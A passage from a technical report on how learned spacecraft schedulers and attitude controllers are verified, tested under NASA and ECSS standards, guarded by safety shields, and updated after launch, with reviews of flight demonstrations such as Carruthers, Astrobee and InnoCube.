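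Closed-loop verification has to follow the satellite through time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe each step as

x′ = x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ

Here x is the present state, x′ is the next state, F is the system's natural motion, u is the network's command, B describes how the command acts on the system, ε is a limited disturbance and δ is the length of the step. The program starts with a range of possible states and calculates a range that is certain to contain every next state. It repeats this for each step and checks that the range never contains an unsafe state.

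The calculated range is usually a little too wide, and the excess can compound with each step. If each step made the range 5% wider than necessary, it would be about four times too wide after 30 steps and more than 130 times too wide after 100. It may then include unsafe states that the real system could never reach, so Akinwande and colleagues stress that an inconclusive result does not mean the system is unsafe.

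The program CLIPPER was tested on 12 standard problems, eight of which had a safety or target condition that holds. It proved the condition for six of those eight, more than any of the five programs it was compared with. One of the six was an attitude-control problem with six state variables, which CLIPPER verified over 30 steps of 0.1 seconds in 3.5 seconds of computing. None of the programs could verify a spacecraft docking problem with four variables and 40 steps.

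The attitude proof covers three seconds of motion. A single 95-minute orbit would need 57,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and the full simulation of an imaging satellite can have thousands of variables, compared with six in the proof. Hobbs and colleagues consider formal verification of neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control for the same reasons. CLIPPER is a clear improvement, but its results are still far from a proof that a scheduler will keep a spacecraft's battery charged for five years.

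Verifying a small shield is much easier than verifying everything the network might do. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) designed a shield for deep-space missions that enforces nine safety rules written in temporal logic. The shield predicts whether a command would break a rule, and a program called Kind 2 checked that these predictions are sound, meaning that they never miss a violation that the shield's model of the spacecraft allows. The network itself can remain unverified, but the proof, like any shield's guarantee, holds only for that model.

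### Errors in the simulator

More runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but they can't correct a mistake in the simulator. For example, the base load of the Colorado group's simulated satellite is uncertain and may be 20 W or 80 W. If engineers simulated the lower load and the real satellite drew the higher one, 92,000 perfect runs would give them a very precise estimate of the risk at 20 W, but not of the real satellite's risk at 80 W.

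This puts a ceiling on the confidence that simulation can provide. Suppose engineers think there is a 2% chance that their simulator contains a serious error, and that a satellite would survive only half the time if it did. Even if the simulated satellite never failed, their estimate of survival should be at most

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%

More runs would not raise this figure. The engineers would have to find and correct errors in the simulator, for example by measuring the real panels, battery and wheels.

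Hobbs and colleagues compared their simulations with flight data. After the flight, they reran the simulations with the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. The simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the measured one. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after large turns.

That agreement is encouraging for a network like this one, which only had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of its goal. An imaging scheduler is more sensitive to settling time because the satellite can't take a picture until it is steady. If settling takes ten seconds longer than in the simulator, the satellite may miss pictures and use more energy than expected. The comparison also covered only pointing during a short test, so it can't show whether a simulator correctly predicts a battery's state after three years.

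Some errors affect every method. If engineers forget that pictures share memory with the flight software, this danger will be missing from the hazard list, the random simulations, the search and the proof. Hardware tests are more likely to expose it, but only if they run long enough to fill the memory.

### How researchers have tested learned policies

Lu and colleagues reviewed work available through October 2026 and sorted 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft by how researchers had tested their policies.

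| Main test setting | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |
| Randomised simulation, or conditions outside those used in training | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Closed-loop hardware test | 5 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| In orbit | 3 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |

Only 14 of the 203 papers, or about 7%, fall into the four groups that involve orbit, hardware or flight software. The three papers about tests in orbit cover only the InnoCube and space-station demonstrations.

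The table understates the use of detailed simulators because Lu and colleagues put each paper into only one group and gave randomised tests priority over high-fidelity simulation, so a study that ran random tests in a detailed simulator counts among the 52. The hardware groups should also be read with care. In one study, eight model spacecraft floated on air bearings and followed paths that the researchers had calculated beforehand, so the learned policy never controlled the hardware.

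Lu and colleagues found that studies of mission-level scheduling still rely on simulation. The hardware results come mainly from policies that point or steer a spacecraft. These tests typically last minutes or hours, so a scheduler that slowly drains its battery over 50 orbits would pass most of them.

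## How flight assurance differs from testing software on the ground

Short tests can miss slow faults in ground software too. A web service may use slightly more memory every hour until it crashes, and a ten-minute test would not catch this. But its operators can watch memory use rise, restart the program and go back to an earlier version, so customers usually lose only a few minutes of service. A satellite's operators may not be able to do any of this in time, so they need much stronger evidence before they let a scheduler take control.

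### What operators lose in orbit

The table compares a satellite with an ordinary commercial service. Engineers who build railway signals or hospital equipment also face irreversible failures, and they work more like spacecraft engineers.

| | Ordinary ground service | Satellite in low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Continuous | During contacts of up to about 12 minutes, plus stored records |
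| Restart | A person can restart or replace the machine | Possible only while the battery and radio work |
| Return to an old version | Takes minutes, and backups can restore lost data | Restores the software, but not the charge or the propellant |
| Release | To a few users first | To the whole satellite at once |
| Computing power | Engineers can add more | Fixed at launch |
| Test environment | A copy of the real servers | Simulators and laboratories that each reproduce part of space |

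With six ten-minute contacts a day, operators are in touch with the satellite about 4% of the time. A scheduler that chooses a task every one to five minutes makes between 290 and 1,440 decisions a day, nearly all while the satellite is out of contact. Operators can use stored records to diagnose a bad decision, but only if the satellite survives to send them.

Gradual release also works less well for satellites. A service with a million users can give a new version to 10,000 of them. If it fails for one user in 100, engineers have about 100 failures to study, and the other 990,000 users are unaffected. A company with 100 satellites could update one of them first. But if the new scheduler has a 1% chance of losing a satellite in six days, a six-day trial on one satellite will end without a loss 99% of the time. The company would then update the other 99 and lose about one satellite every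 six days.

Laboratories can reproduce some conditions of space separately. A vacuum chamber can imitate the cold and the lack of air, an air bearing can let hardware rotate freely, and a particle beam can imitate the radiation. No laboratory combines all of these for five years while the battery ages.

### From written requirements to learned weights

Conventional flight assurance depends on being able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. If a satellite must charge when its battery falls below 25% in sunlight, engineers can point to the line of code that does this and the tests that check it. They can also start from any line and find the requirement that justifies it. Reviewers read the code, and on important missions an independent team checks it again.

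For safety-critical software, NASA also requires complete modified condition/decision coverage of the code, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the charging rule: battery at 20% in sunlight (charge), battery at 30% in sunlight (don't charge) and battery at 20% in eclipse (don't charge).

Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. The network's program multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function and repeats this for the next layer. Making a single decision runs nearly every line. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, one observation will usually cover both of its outcomes, because some neurons' sums are negative and others positive. The tests could therefore reach 100% coverage without ever including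 a case where the battery is low.

NASA's complexity limit has the same weakness. It allows at most 15 independent paths through a safety-critical component. The network would easily meet this limit because its code has few loops, but its behaviour depends on its weights, which neither measure counts.

One substitute for code coverage counts how many neurons a set of tests activates. Nagano and Schaub's network has 1,024 neurons in its two hidden layers, and a modest set of tests might activate each of them at least once. But the neurons work in combination, and they have about 10³⁰⁸ possible on-off patterns. Many of these patterns can never occur, but any set of tests will still cover only a tiny fraction of the rest.

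Testers of ordinary code can use one test case to represent many. If battery charges of 20% and 24% lead to the same branch of the program, a test at 20% is good evidence of what the program will do at 24%. A neural network has no such branches, so its choice at 24% might differ. A bad choice is still easy to reproduce, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input.

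Reviews and independent verification keep much of their value if they examine the training instead of the weights. Nobody can find the charging rule by reading 373,000 weights, but reviewers can read the reward, the simulator's settings and the list of training conditions. A reviewer might well have noticed that the Colorado group's simulator may count a 20 W load four times. An independent team can also run the finished policy in its own simulator.

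### The rules in force

NASA's main binding document on software engineering is *NPR 7150.2D*, which includes requirements for design, testing and version control. This edition took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027. It sorts software into classes from A, for crewed spaceflight, to F, for office computing, with stricter requirements for the higher classes. A private company has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it to. *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* (Tashakkor, 2024) notes that NASA's centres and projects can add their own requirements.

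A second document, NASA's mandatory *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022), is for the people who check the software. It covers assurance, safety and independent verification from the first concept until the software is retired. Software is generally safety-critical under these rules if it can contribute to a hazard or helps control one. A scheduler that could drain the battery may qualify, and its shield almost certainly would.

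Neither document has separate requirements for learned weights. NASA treats AI as software subject to its ordinary development processes, so a network has to meet the same requirements as any other program, including those poorly suited to networks.

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in NASA's non-binding software handbook, recommends limiting AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the responsible authority has approved a documented safety case. It also states that no provable way yet exists to certify learned software for safety-critical roles. A project may still use a network in such a role if it can explain why, vet its plans for training and testing, and determine whether anything else checks the network's actions before they take effect. Much of the topic concerns language models, and its advice on invented facts and malicious prompts is of little use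 for a scheduler.

European projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), an initiative of space agencies and industry. The current edition of its main software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1 (ECSS, 2025), covers requirements, design, verification, operations and maintenance. Each project selects and adapts the requirements to suit its mission, a step called tailoring, and the contract makes the tailored requirements binding.

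ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers only guidance. The handbook acknowledges that the existing quality requirements suit deterministic control programs rather than learning systems. It advises projects to apply the existing standards as far as they can and to add evidence about the data, the model and the surrounding system.

The handbook focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed collection of examples. It suggests training on 80% of the examples, tuning on 10% and holding back the last 10% for the final test. A scheduler has no fixed collection, because each action changes what it observes next. The nearest equivalent is to hold back some orbits, target layouts and hardware conditions until the final test. The handbook describes reinforcement learning only briefly and doesn't specify how long a policy should run without failure in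 simulation.

More specific rules may follow, since an ECSS chart current as of October 2025 lists a standard for machine-learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, but its text does not appear to be public yet. An ESA project meant to help extend the handbook covered fault detection, camera-based navigation and Earth observation, but not task scheduling. Safety Critical Labs' *AI Requirements Framework* (2026) proposes requirements in nine areas that existing software standards do not address, including test coverage for learned models and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

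### What can take the place of readable code

If engineers can't read the rule inside a network, they can define the conditions in which it may operate and test it under those conditions. ECSS recommends writing down this range of conditions, called the operational design domain. For the imaging satellite, it might be a battery capacity of 110 to 160 Wh, four working wheels, eclipses of up to 36 minutes and 1,000 to 10,000 targets.

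Flight software can then check whether the satellite is still inside this domain. If a wheel fails, the satellite is outside it, and the scheduler should hand control to something simpler, such as a stored schedule with few pictures and plenty of charging.

Defining the domain by a range for each quantity is not enough, because combinations matter. If the battery is low in 2% of training steps and a wheel is spinning fast in 2%, and the two are independent, both occur in only one step in 2,500. ECSS also notes that a system can perform worse even when every input stays in its range, because it may spend more time in a part of the domain where it was always weak. The domain, like a hazard list, also includes only the conditions that somebody thought of.

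Evidence about the simulator also becomes more important, because a learned scheduler is trained in the simulator as well as tested in it. A wrong battery model makes tests misleading in any project, but here the policy also learns when to charge from that model. Suppose the satellite has to store 40 Wh before an eclipse. If the simulated battery gains energy at 120 W, the policy can learn to start charging 20 minutes before the eclipse. If the real battery gains only 100 W, the satellite enters the eclipse with 33 Wh. A test in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

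ECSS considers that data from a good simulator running the actual flight software generally differ very little from real data, though the differences are hard to measure. It suggests calibrating the simulator with measurements where they exist. NASA warns that a network trained on simulated data adds its own approximation to the simulator's. *Appendix A. Definitions*, part of NASA's software requirements, defines accreditation as official acceptance of a simulation for a specific purpose. Training and final testing are different purposes, so a careful project would accredit the simulator for each, or use a second simulator for the tests.

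The shield needs its own tests. Engineers could replace the network with a program written to make bad choices, such as taking a picture whenever the shield allows it and never choosing to charge. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's policy trained without battery or wheel limits provided a mild version of this test, and nearly all the satellites it controlled survived with a shield. A program that searches for the worst permitted action would be a harder test.

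A safety case combines all this evidence in a structured argument. NASA's guidance asks for the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk, which reviewers examine at the formal decision points of a project. For the imaging satellite, the core might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler gives up control when the satellite leaves its operating domain | Tests with faults and unusual conditions | Nobody listed the condition, or a sensor gives a wrong reading |
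| The shield acts while there is still time | A proof for the safety model, and simulations with a deliberately bad scheduler | The safety model leaves out something important, such as the next eclipse |
| Charging and desaturation work when the shield selects them | Tests of the panels, wheels and thrusters | A wheel fails, or the thruster settings are wrong |
| Safe mode works if the shield fails | Tests in which the scheduler and shield stop | They share a computer, sensor or power supply with safe mode |

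The argument fails if the claim in any row is false. If each of the four claims independently had a 98% chance of being true, there would be a 92% chance that all of them were true. The third and fourth rows would deserve the most attention, because Hitomi had wrong thruster settings and Lewis had a safe mode that didn't work.

The table does not show how much evidence is enough. NASA (2024) raised this question about learned components in a set of slides, and the current standards give no number.

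### Relying on a small shield

The safety case is simpler if the satellite's survival depends on the shield and not on the network. The ECSS handbook calls this design a safety cage. The idea is older than modern neural networks, and the handbook cites a 1991 paper on a railway signalling system in which a separate program checked each command, and a 2003 study that applied a similar check to autonomous software on spacecraft.

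This design suits the European ECSS standards, which grade software from A, the most critical, to D. Software whose failure could end the mission is category B if nothing else prevents the loss. An adequate safeguard lowers it to category C, but the safeguard itself is category B if it is also software. The stricter category B requirements then apply to a short program that people can read, instead of to the scheduler's 373,000 weights.

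The grades depend on how a project classifies the loss of its satellite. ECSS's dependability criteria put loss of mission in the second most severe class, but its safety criteria put "loss of system" in the most severe one. If a project classified losing the satellite as "loss of system", a scheduler without a shield would be in category A, which the handbook excludes. With a shield, the scheduler would be in category B and the shield in category A.

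An operator procedure can also count as a safeguard, but it has to work in time. A satellite that can't point its panels at the Sun may drain its battery in less than one orbit, before it next passes over a ground station.

The case for the design is strong because engineers can trace every line of a small shield to a requirement, achieve full code coverage and sometimes prove that the shield follows its rules, as Shojaei did. The proof holds for any network, so the team can improve the scheduler without repeating the proof. The design also fits the view of an expert panel in Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* that misleading output is a problem for the whole system, whether or not it uses AI.

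Under the ECSS conditions, the shield should not rely on machine learning, so a learned fault detector cannot be the only safeguard. In category B, the shield and the network should share as little power supply, memory and data wiring as possible. For command and control, the shield should normally run in step with the network so that it can stop a bad command before it takes effect.

The shield also needs reliable inputs. An example in the handbook uses temperature sensors to work out which side of a spacecraft faces the Sun, as a rough check on a network that sets the angle of the solar panels. This check does not depend on the calculated attitude, so it could catch an error like Hitomi's if the panels turned far enough from the Sun.

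The main objection is that a safe satellite can still be useless. A scheduler that always charged its battery and desaturated its wheels would satisfy the shield's rules but take no pictures. A shield's interruptions can also leave tasks unfinished, as in Reed and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues point out that the performance of such hybrid designs depends on the complete system, so good results from the network alone would not show that the satellite will perform well.

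Operators can accept weaker evidence about a learned scheduler's performance than about the satellite's survival, because poor performance is reversible. If the satellite returns too few pictures, operators will notice and can upload a better network.

Hazards that the shield doesn't check are more serious. The hand-written rule would allow a policy to use propellant on needless desaturation, or to wear out the battery by draining it close to the permitted limit on every orbit. Both losses are irreversible, and they build up through decisions that don't look dangerous individually.

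The design is therefore convincing for fast, well-understood failures, such as a battery that runs out before sunrise. It is much weaker for slow damage and for anything missing from the list of limits. Engineers can skip a formal proof of the network, but they still need to run long simulations that track wear, propellant and the number of pictures.

### Changing the scheduler after launch

Operators may want to replace the network's weights when the battery ages, customers ask for different targets or the network performs poorly. ECSS strongly advises providing a secure way to upload new weights or the whole program, and keeping the original and other stable versions.

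Uploading a new network can be slow. Nagano and Schaub's network, which takes up 1.5 megabytes with 32-bit weights, would need 50 minutes over a command link of 4 kilobits per second, or five ten-minute contacts. With 8-bit weights, it would need about 12 minutes. The satellite should keep using the old network until the new one has arrived complete and passed a checksum.

Training on board would avoid the upload, but ECSS considers it unsuitable for most space systems. Onboard training needs special computing equipment, and the satellite would have to send a lot of data to the ground before anyone could check the result. A network that learns in flight may also take actions that produce useful training data instead of actions that serve the mission. ECSS recommends sending selected flight data to the ground and retraining there.

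After a learned scheduler is retrained, it is hard to tell which tests need repeating. When programmers correct one function in ordinary software, they can trace which other parts use it and repeat the tests for those. Retraining can change nearly every weight, so a policy retrained to handle a new kind of target may also start charging the battery later than before. Training is also partly random, and ECSS notes that the same process with the same data can produce a different result each time.

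Neither NASA's guidance nor the ECSS handbook specifies how much a project must re-test after retraining. A sensible plan could be:

| Change | Simulated flights | Shield | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same inputs and actions | Repeat all | Proof still holds | Short test on the flight processor |
| Same network with fewer bits per weight | Repeat all | Proof still holds | Full test on the flight processor |
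| New action | Repeat all | Add the action's effects and prove again | Test the action on real equipment |
| New shield limits | Repeat all | Prove again | Repeat the shield's tests |
| Aged battery or failed wheel | Repeat with measured values | Rebuild the safety model | Compare with flight data |

The simulations need repeating for a new network even when the shield's proof still holds. Each action the shield permits can carry a small risk, and the new network may choose the riskier ones more often. By the earlier estimate, the computing takes weeks.

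Once the new network is on board, it can first run alongside the old one. Both receive the same observations, but the satellite carries out only the old network's choices. Recording all 181 inputs for 1,440 decisions a day takes about one megabyte, roughly the size of one picture in the Colorado simulation. Engineers can download the cases in which the networks disagree and simulate the outcome of each choice.

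Shadow operation is good at finding crashes, slow responses and inputs in the wrong units, but poor at finding a policy that slowly drains the battery. The old network keeps the battery charged, so the new one never runs at the charge levels its own decisions would produce.

The next step is to give the new network limited control. ECSS describes a canary deployment, in which a new program handles a small share of the cases and gets more if it does well. On a single satellite, this has to be a share of the time. For example, the network might control one orbit a day, starting with the battery above 90% and ending at a ground contact. Operators could then extend its control to three orbits, then a full day, then a week, and let it start with less charge.

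These trials can't show that the risk is very low, because thirty successful orbits are still compatible with a risk of nearly 10% per orbit. The trials are more useful as a check on the simulator. If the simulator predicts 62% charge at the end of an orbit and the satellite has 55%, the engineers should find the reason before they extend the network's authority, even though nothing has failed.

The satellite also needs a way to withdraw that authority between contacts. If the shield normally overrides 1.5% of the network's choices and the rate rises to 10% over a day, the flight software could return to the old network or to a stored schedule. The old network is a safe choice only if the satellite still resembles the one it was trained for. After three years of battery ageing, the old network may be more dangerous than the new one, even though it passed every test before launch.

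## What flights with learned systems have shown

The learned scheduler with the longest record on a real mission plans observations for NASA's Carruthers observatory. It has run only on the ground, on a workstation, and people check every schedule before they send it up. In space, learned networks have analysed images, and some have controlled how a satellite or a robot moved, usually for a few minutes at a time. In August 2026 a satellite followed an onboard planner for 24 hours, but the companies behind the test did not state whether the planner used a learned network.

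### Carruthers and its scheduler on the ground

Carruthers launched in September 2025 and orbits the L1 point, about 1.5 million km from Earth toward the Sun. Its two cameras point the same way, each with its own wheel of six filters, and the network chooses what they observe and in what order. Zhang and colleagues, who built the scheduler, report that it had been the mission's default throughout the six months between launch and their writing.

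Planning each image separately would be too hard to learn. A two-month schedule needs roughly 4,300 images, and each can have any of 341 targets, 36 filter combinations and 60 exposure times, or about 737,000 options. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined images into activity blocks, fixed sequences that the network schedules with one decision each. To make a block for a star, a program calculates how much exposure the star needs through each filter and splits it into images shorter than an hour. It also leaves time for the filter wheels to turn and the spacecraft to settle.

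With blocks, the network has 342 options at each step and makes about 900 decisions. Blocks also simplify the safety review, because operators can check the images inside each block once and then check only the sequence of blocks.

An action mask removes every block that would break a power or thermal limit, or that overlaps a period operators have set aside for communications, manoeuvres or desaturation. At a typical step, the mask removes about 90% of the blocks. The power and thermal limits depend on how far the solar panels are turned from the Sun, since a larger angle brings less power and more heat. Zhang and colleagues divide the permitted angles into three regimes.

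| Regime | Battery | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges | At least eight hours without a break in every 24; the only regime allowed within eight hours of a reserved period |
| 2 | Drains | At most eight hours a day |
| 3 | Drains | At most 12 hours in four weeks |

Training takes about five hours on one workstation, which simulates 24 copies of the mission at once. The trained network chooses partly at random, so it can produce many different schedules. Zhang and colleagues use it to generate 50 complete schedules, which takes about half an hour. Of those that follow all the rules, they keep the one with the lowest predicted calibration error. The mission operations team and the science operations team each check it before upload.

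In experiments after the final tuning, 99% of the generated schedules followed every rule. The rest left out a required observation, which reduces the scientific return but does not endanger the spacecraft. With the same number of training steps, an ordinary version of the training method consistently failed to find a schedule that followed the rules.

Zhang and colleagues compared the network with three simpler methods, whose schedules needed some manual correction. For two months of observations, the network's predicted calibration error was 25% lower than that of the best simple method. The network also spent 31% of the time on stars instead of 37%, which left more time for observing the Earth's outer atmosphere, the mission's purpose. For one month, the error was only 4% lower. These errors come from simulated observations, so they do not measure how well the real instrument was calibrated.

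The short training time was useful in a rehearsal before launch, when a reserved period moved by three days and made the existing plan unusable. The science team had 12 hours to replace the plan. They changed the mask, retrained the network and had a valid schedule after about six hours.

### How absolute the protection is

Zhang and colleagues write that the masks provide "absolute guarantees on spacecraft health". If the software is correct, the masks guarantee that no schedule breaks the limits in the table. But those limits came from pre-launch models of how much power the panels produce, how much the equipment uses and how fast it heats up, so a schedule within them may be unsafe if the models are wrong.

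Engineers revised the spacecraft's power budget only weeks before delivery. A schedule that fit the old budget could have exceeded the new one, and a mask that still used the old limits would have allowed it.

The network also receives no battery reading. Its 359 inputs include how many more hours the spacecraft may spend in regimes 2 and 3, and how long it has recently spent in regime 1. A scheduler that plans weeks ahead cannot measure future charge, so it relies on the model that converted charge into hours.

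An example with invented numbers shows how an error in that model could drain the battery. The daily limit for regime 2 resets each day, so under the rules as Zhang and colleagues state them, a schedule could use regime 2 for nearly eight hours at the end of one day and nearly eight at the start of the next, with a short return to regime 1 in between. It would then need eight hours of charging. Suppose the model expects regime 2 to drain 3% of the battery's capacity per hour. The schedule would be expected to use about 48% before charging, but if the real drain were twice as high, it would use about 96%.

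A wrong power limit would affect all 50 schedules, because they all use the same limits. Generating many schedules helps when errors are independent. If each schedule independently had a 1% chance of missing a required observation, the chance that all 50 missed it would be negligible. The human checks could also miss a wrong limit, because the two teams that check the schedule also supply the scheduler's inputs.

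The practical danger is probably much smaller than the example suggests. Carruthers is in sunlight almost all the time, so it doesn't have to survive an eclipse every 95 minutes. The scheduler assumes that the spacecraft keeps pointing at its last target until the next task begins, which Zhang and colleagues consider a cautious estimate of power use during turns. Operators can also compare the battery's real charge with the modeled charge and retrain the network the same day. Every schedule obeys the power and thermal limits that engineers wrote down, which is a useful but not absolute guarantee of safety.

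Six months of operation is good evidence for the whole arrangement of network, masks, selection and human review, but weaker evidence for the network alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two teams rejected a schedule, or how the battery's charge and the temperatures compared with the models' predictions. If the teams never found a dangerous schedule, that would be a reason to rely less on their review.

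### A failed docking on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 cm on a side, that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory let a learned network control one for about seven minutes. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, describe eight manoeuvres, including undocking, two turns of 20 degrees and two attempts to dock again.

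The network ran on the Astrobee robot and calculated the force and torque needed to reach a given position. People had chosen the manoeuvres, and Astrobee's standard software still estimated where the robot was. The network therefore acted as a learned attitude controller that also controlled movement in all directions, and it made no scheduling decisions.

During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded the limit set for the network. The software returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked successfully even though it had lost contact with the ground.

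This is a rare example of an automatic fallback working in space when a learned controller had difficulty. However, Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot's position estimate was wrong, and the standard controller uses the same estimate. The standard controller could still hold the robot steady this time, but a worse estimate could have made both controllers fail together, much as Hitomi's faulty attitude estimate caused errors in several systems at once.

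The network failed in one of eight manoeuvres on the station. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same network reached its goal in about 92% of simulated flights with the robot's normal mass. A move counted as successful if it ended within 10 cm and 20 degrees of the goal. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in eight attempts is about 49%, so the failure was not surprising, although the simulated moves differed from those on the station.

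Chapin and colleagues also found that the network made larger errors when undocking in flight than the standard controller did in simulation. The network stopped short of its half-metre goal but stayed within the permitted error. The experiment shows that a network trained entirely in simulation could fly the robot, but gives no reason to prefer it for these simple moves.

### Seven out of seven on InnoCube

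*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a learned attitude controller on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German CubeSat launched in January 2025 into an orbit at about 520 km. The controller commanded the torque of three reaction wheels once per second. Its network ran on the satellite's microcontroller, took 38 milliseconds per decision and was stored in a file of about 105 kilobytes.

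In the first test, on 30 October 2025, operators controlled the experiment live while the satellite was over a ground station. The network brought the satellite within one degree of its goal on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four and a half minutes. In later tests, the satellite carried out a list of manoeuvres without supervision for up to 15 minutes.

A safety cage could switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit. It never did, so the flights did not test this protection. Switching off is unusually safe on InnoCube, because the satellite has solar panels on all four long sides and gains energy even while it tumbles. The Colorado group's simulated imaging satellite has panels on only one side and could run out of power if its controller were switched off.

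Djebko and colleagues ran two series of manoeuvres with both the network and InnoCube's conventional controller. A manoeuvre succeeded if every axis stayed within one degree of the goal for at least 15 seconds.

| Series | Learned controller | Conventional controller | Criterion at which the conventional controller always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.8° |
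| Different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2.0° |

The difference is unlikely to be luck, since a gap as large as 13 of 13 against 5 of 13 would arise by chance only about once in 600 comparisons if all the trials were independent. But the test favored the network. The one-degree criterion came from the reward used to train it, while the conventional controller's most demanding job was to point a reflector within 17 degrees of a ground station. Its designers had therefore not tried to make it especially precise, and nobody adjusted it after launch.

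Djebko and colleagues describe the conventional results as a "contextual reference", not a direct performance comparison. A fair comparison would require tuning both controllers for the same one-degree goal. The published results support the claim that the network met its training goal in orbit, but they don't show that learned controllers are more accurate than well-tuned conventional ones.

The tests behind the one-degree figure measured how well each controller followed its sensors, and the satellite may actually have pointed elsewhere. InnoCube has no star tracker, and in these tests the software calculated its attitude by adding up gyroscope readings from a starting value the team had chosen. If the gyroscope had a remaining error of 0.02 degrees per second, the satellite's true attitude would drift by a degree in 50 seconds while the data showed it holding still. Both controllers used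 the same gyroscope, so this doesn't favour either of them.

The most convincing result is that the network worked on hardware that behaved differently from the simulation. After power-up, each wheel might not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the wheels sometimes failed to respond at low speeds. Neither problem was present in training, yet the network still reached its goal every time. The seven repeated turns took longer in orbit, averaging 66 seconds compared with 34 seconds in simulation. An extra half-minute per turn could matter for a scheduler whose targets stay in view for only two minutes.

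The team originally trained a second network to control the magnetic coils and keep the wheels near a chosen speed. That process took more than 2,000 seconds (33 minutes), which was too long for a 12-minute ground contact or the 15-minute limit the team later set for safety and power reasons. The team therefore did not fly the second network, and Djebko and colleagues name learned momentum management as their next step.

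InnoCube is sometimes compared with an earlier experiment on the European satellite OPS-SAT, in which a neural network was meant to adjust a conventional controller's commands. Lu and colleagues point out that the runs in orbit tested the connecting software without the network, so OPS-SAT never flew under learned control.

### The demonstrations of 2026

On 28 July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat. The laboratory said it had trained the network by reinforcement learning and uploaded it to the satellite (AFRL, 2026). Within one orbit and without human intervention, the network steered the satellite to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions.

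This may be the flight for which Hobbs and colleagues tested their pointing network, which left the turns to a conventional controller. AFRL's announcement does not name the satellite or describe which tasks the network handled, so the match is only probable. Either way, the network selected where the satellite pointed and had no reported control over charging, data or desaturation.

The flight also carried a watchdog, meant to detect unfamiliar situations and switch to a backup, and a runtime-assurance system, meant to change unsafe commands. Both ran only in "shadow mode", meaning the software recorded their responses but did not act on them. AFRL does not mention whether the satellite's ordinary fault protection could have taken over.

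Shadow mode is a sensible way to try out a guard, because a false alarm can't disrupt the mission. Such a test is useful for showing how often each guard would have stepped in and whether it would have been right, but AFRL has published neither result. It also hasn't published any measurement of how accurately the network pointed the satellite.

The closest thing to onboard scheduling came a month later. Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, announced that its Hivemind software, which it had previously used on aircraft, had run on a satellite owned by the company NOVI Space. The satellite led a group of six, but the other five were simulated. Hivemind weighed imaging tasks against the spacecraft's health, battery charge and pointing. The satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands in 24 hours, or about one every eight minutes.

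A second program, SAFE, made by the company Sedaro, had to approve each command. It works somewhat like the shields described earlier. According to Sedaro, SAFE uses an onboard simulator of the spacecraft to predict what a command would do before the satellite carries it out. In a separate experiment without Hivemind, SAFE and the simulator increased the satellite's success rate in starting contacts through the Iridium network by eight percentage points.

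Shield AI calls Hivemind an AI pilot but does not state whether a trained network made these scheduling decisions. Conventional optimisation can also balance several goals, so the flight can't be counted as a test of a learned scheduler without more information. The announcement also leaves out how many commands SAFE rejected, so readers can't tell whether Hivemind chose well by itself or SAFE often had to block its commands.

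It is also unclear how much human operators did. SatNews (2026) reports that the software needed no real-time intervention from operators on the ground. Shield AI credits NOVI's operators with "verification and validation", and Sedaro's chief executive describes a system that lets operators validate decisions before the satellite carries them out. These statements are compatible if operators approved the commands in advance, or if they only tested the software before the experiment, which would have made the satellite far more independent.

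SatNews published *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* in November 2026. Ubotica makes software that analyses images on board satellites. Conventional planning programs can also schedule tasks on board, so the headline alone does not show that a learned policy chose the tasks.

In an earlier Ubotica flight, the satellite CogniSAT-6 used AI to choose its pictures without a learned scheduler. Ubotica reports that in July 2025, working with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), it had the satellite tilt forward and photograph the ground 500 km ahead. The satellite analyzed the scene on board, chose what to image and turned back in time to take the picture, with no human involved. It was moving at about 7 km per second over the ground, so it had roughly 70 seconds to do this.

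JPL lists cloud avoidance as the purpose of this kind of targeting on CogniSAT-6. A network could detect clouds, and a simple rule could then skip cloudy targets. If the network mistook snow for cloud, the spacecraft could miss a picture. The network couldn't drain the battery by itself, because it wouldn't be used to choose between taking a picture and charging.

### Power, memory and momentum together

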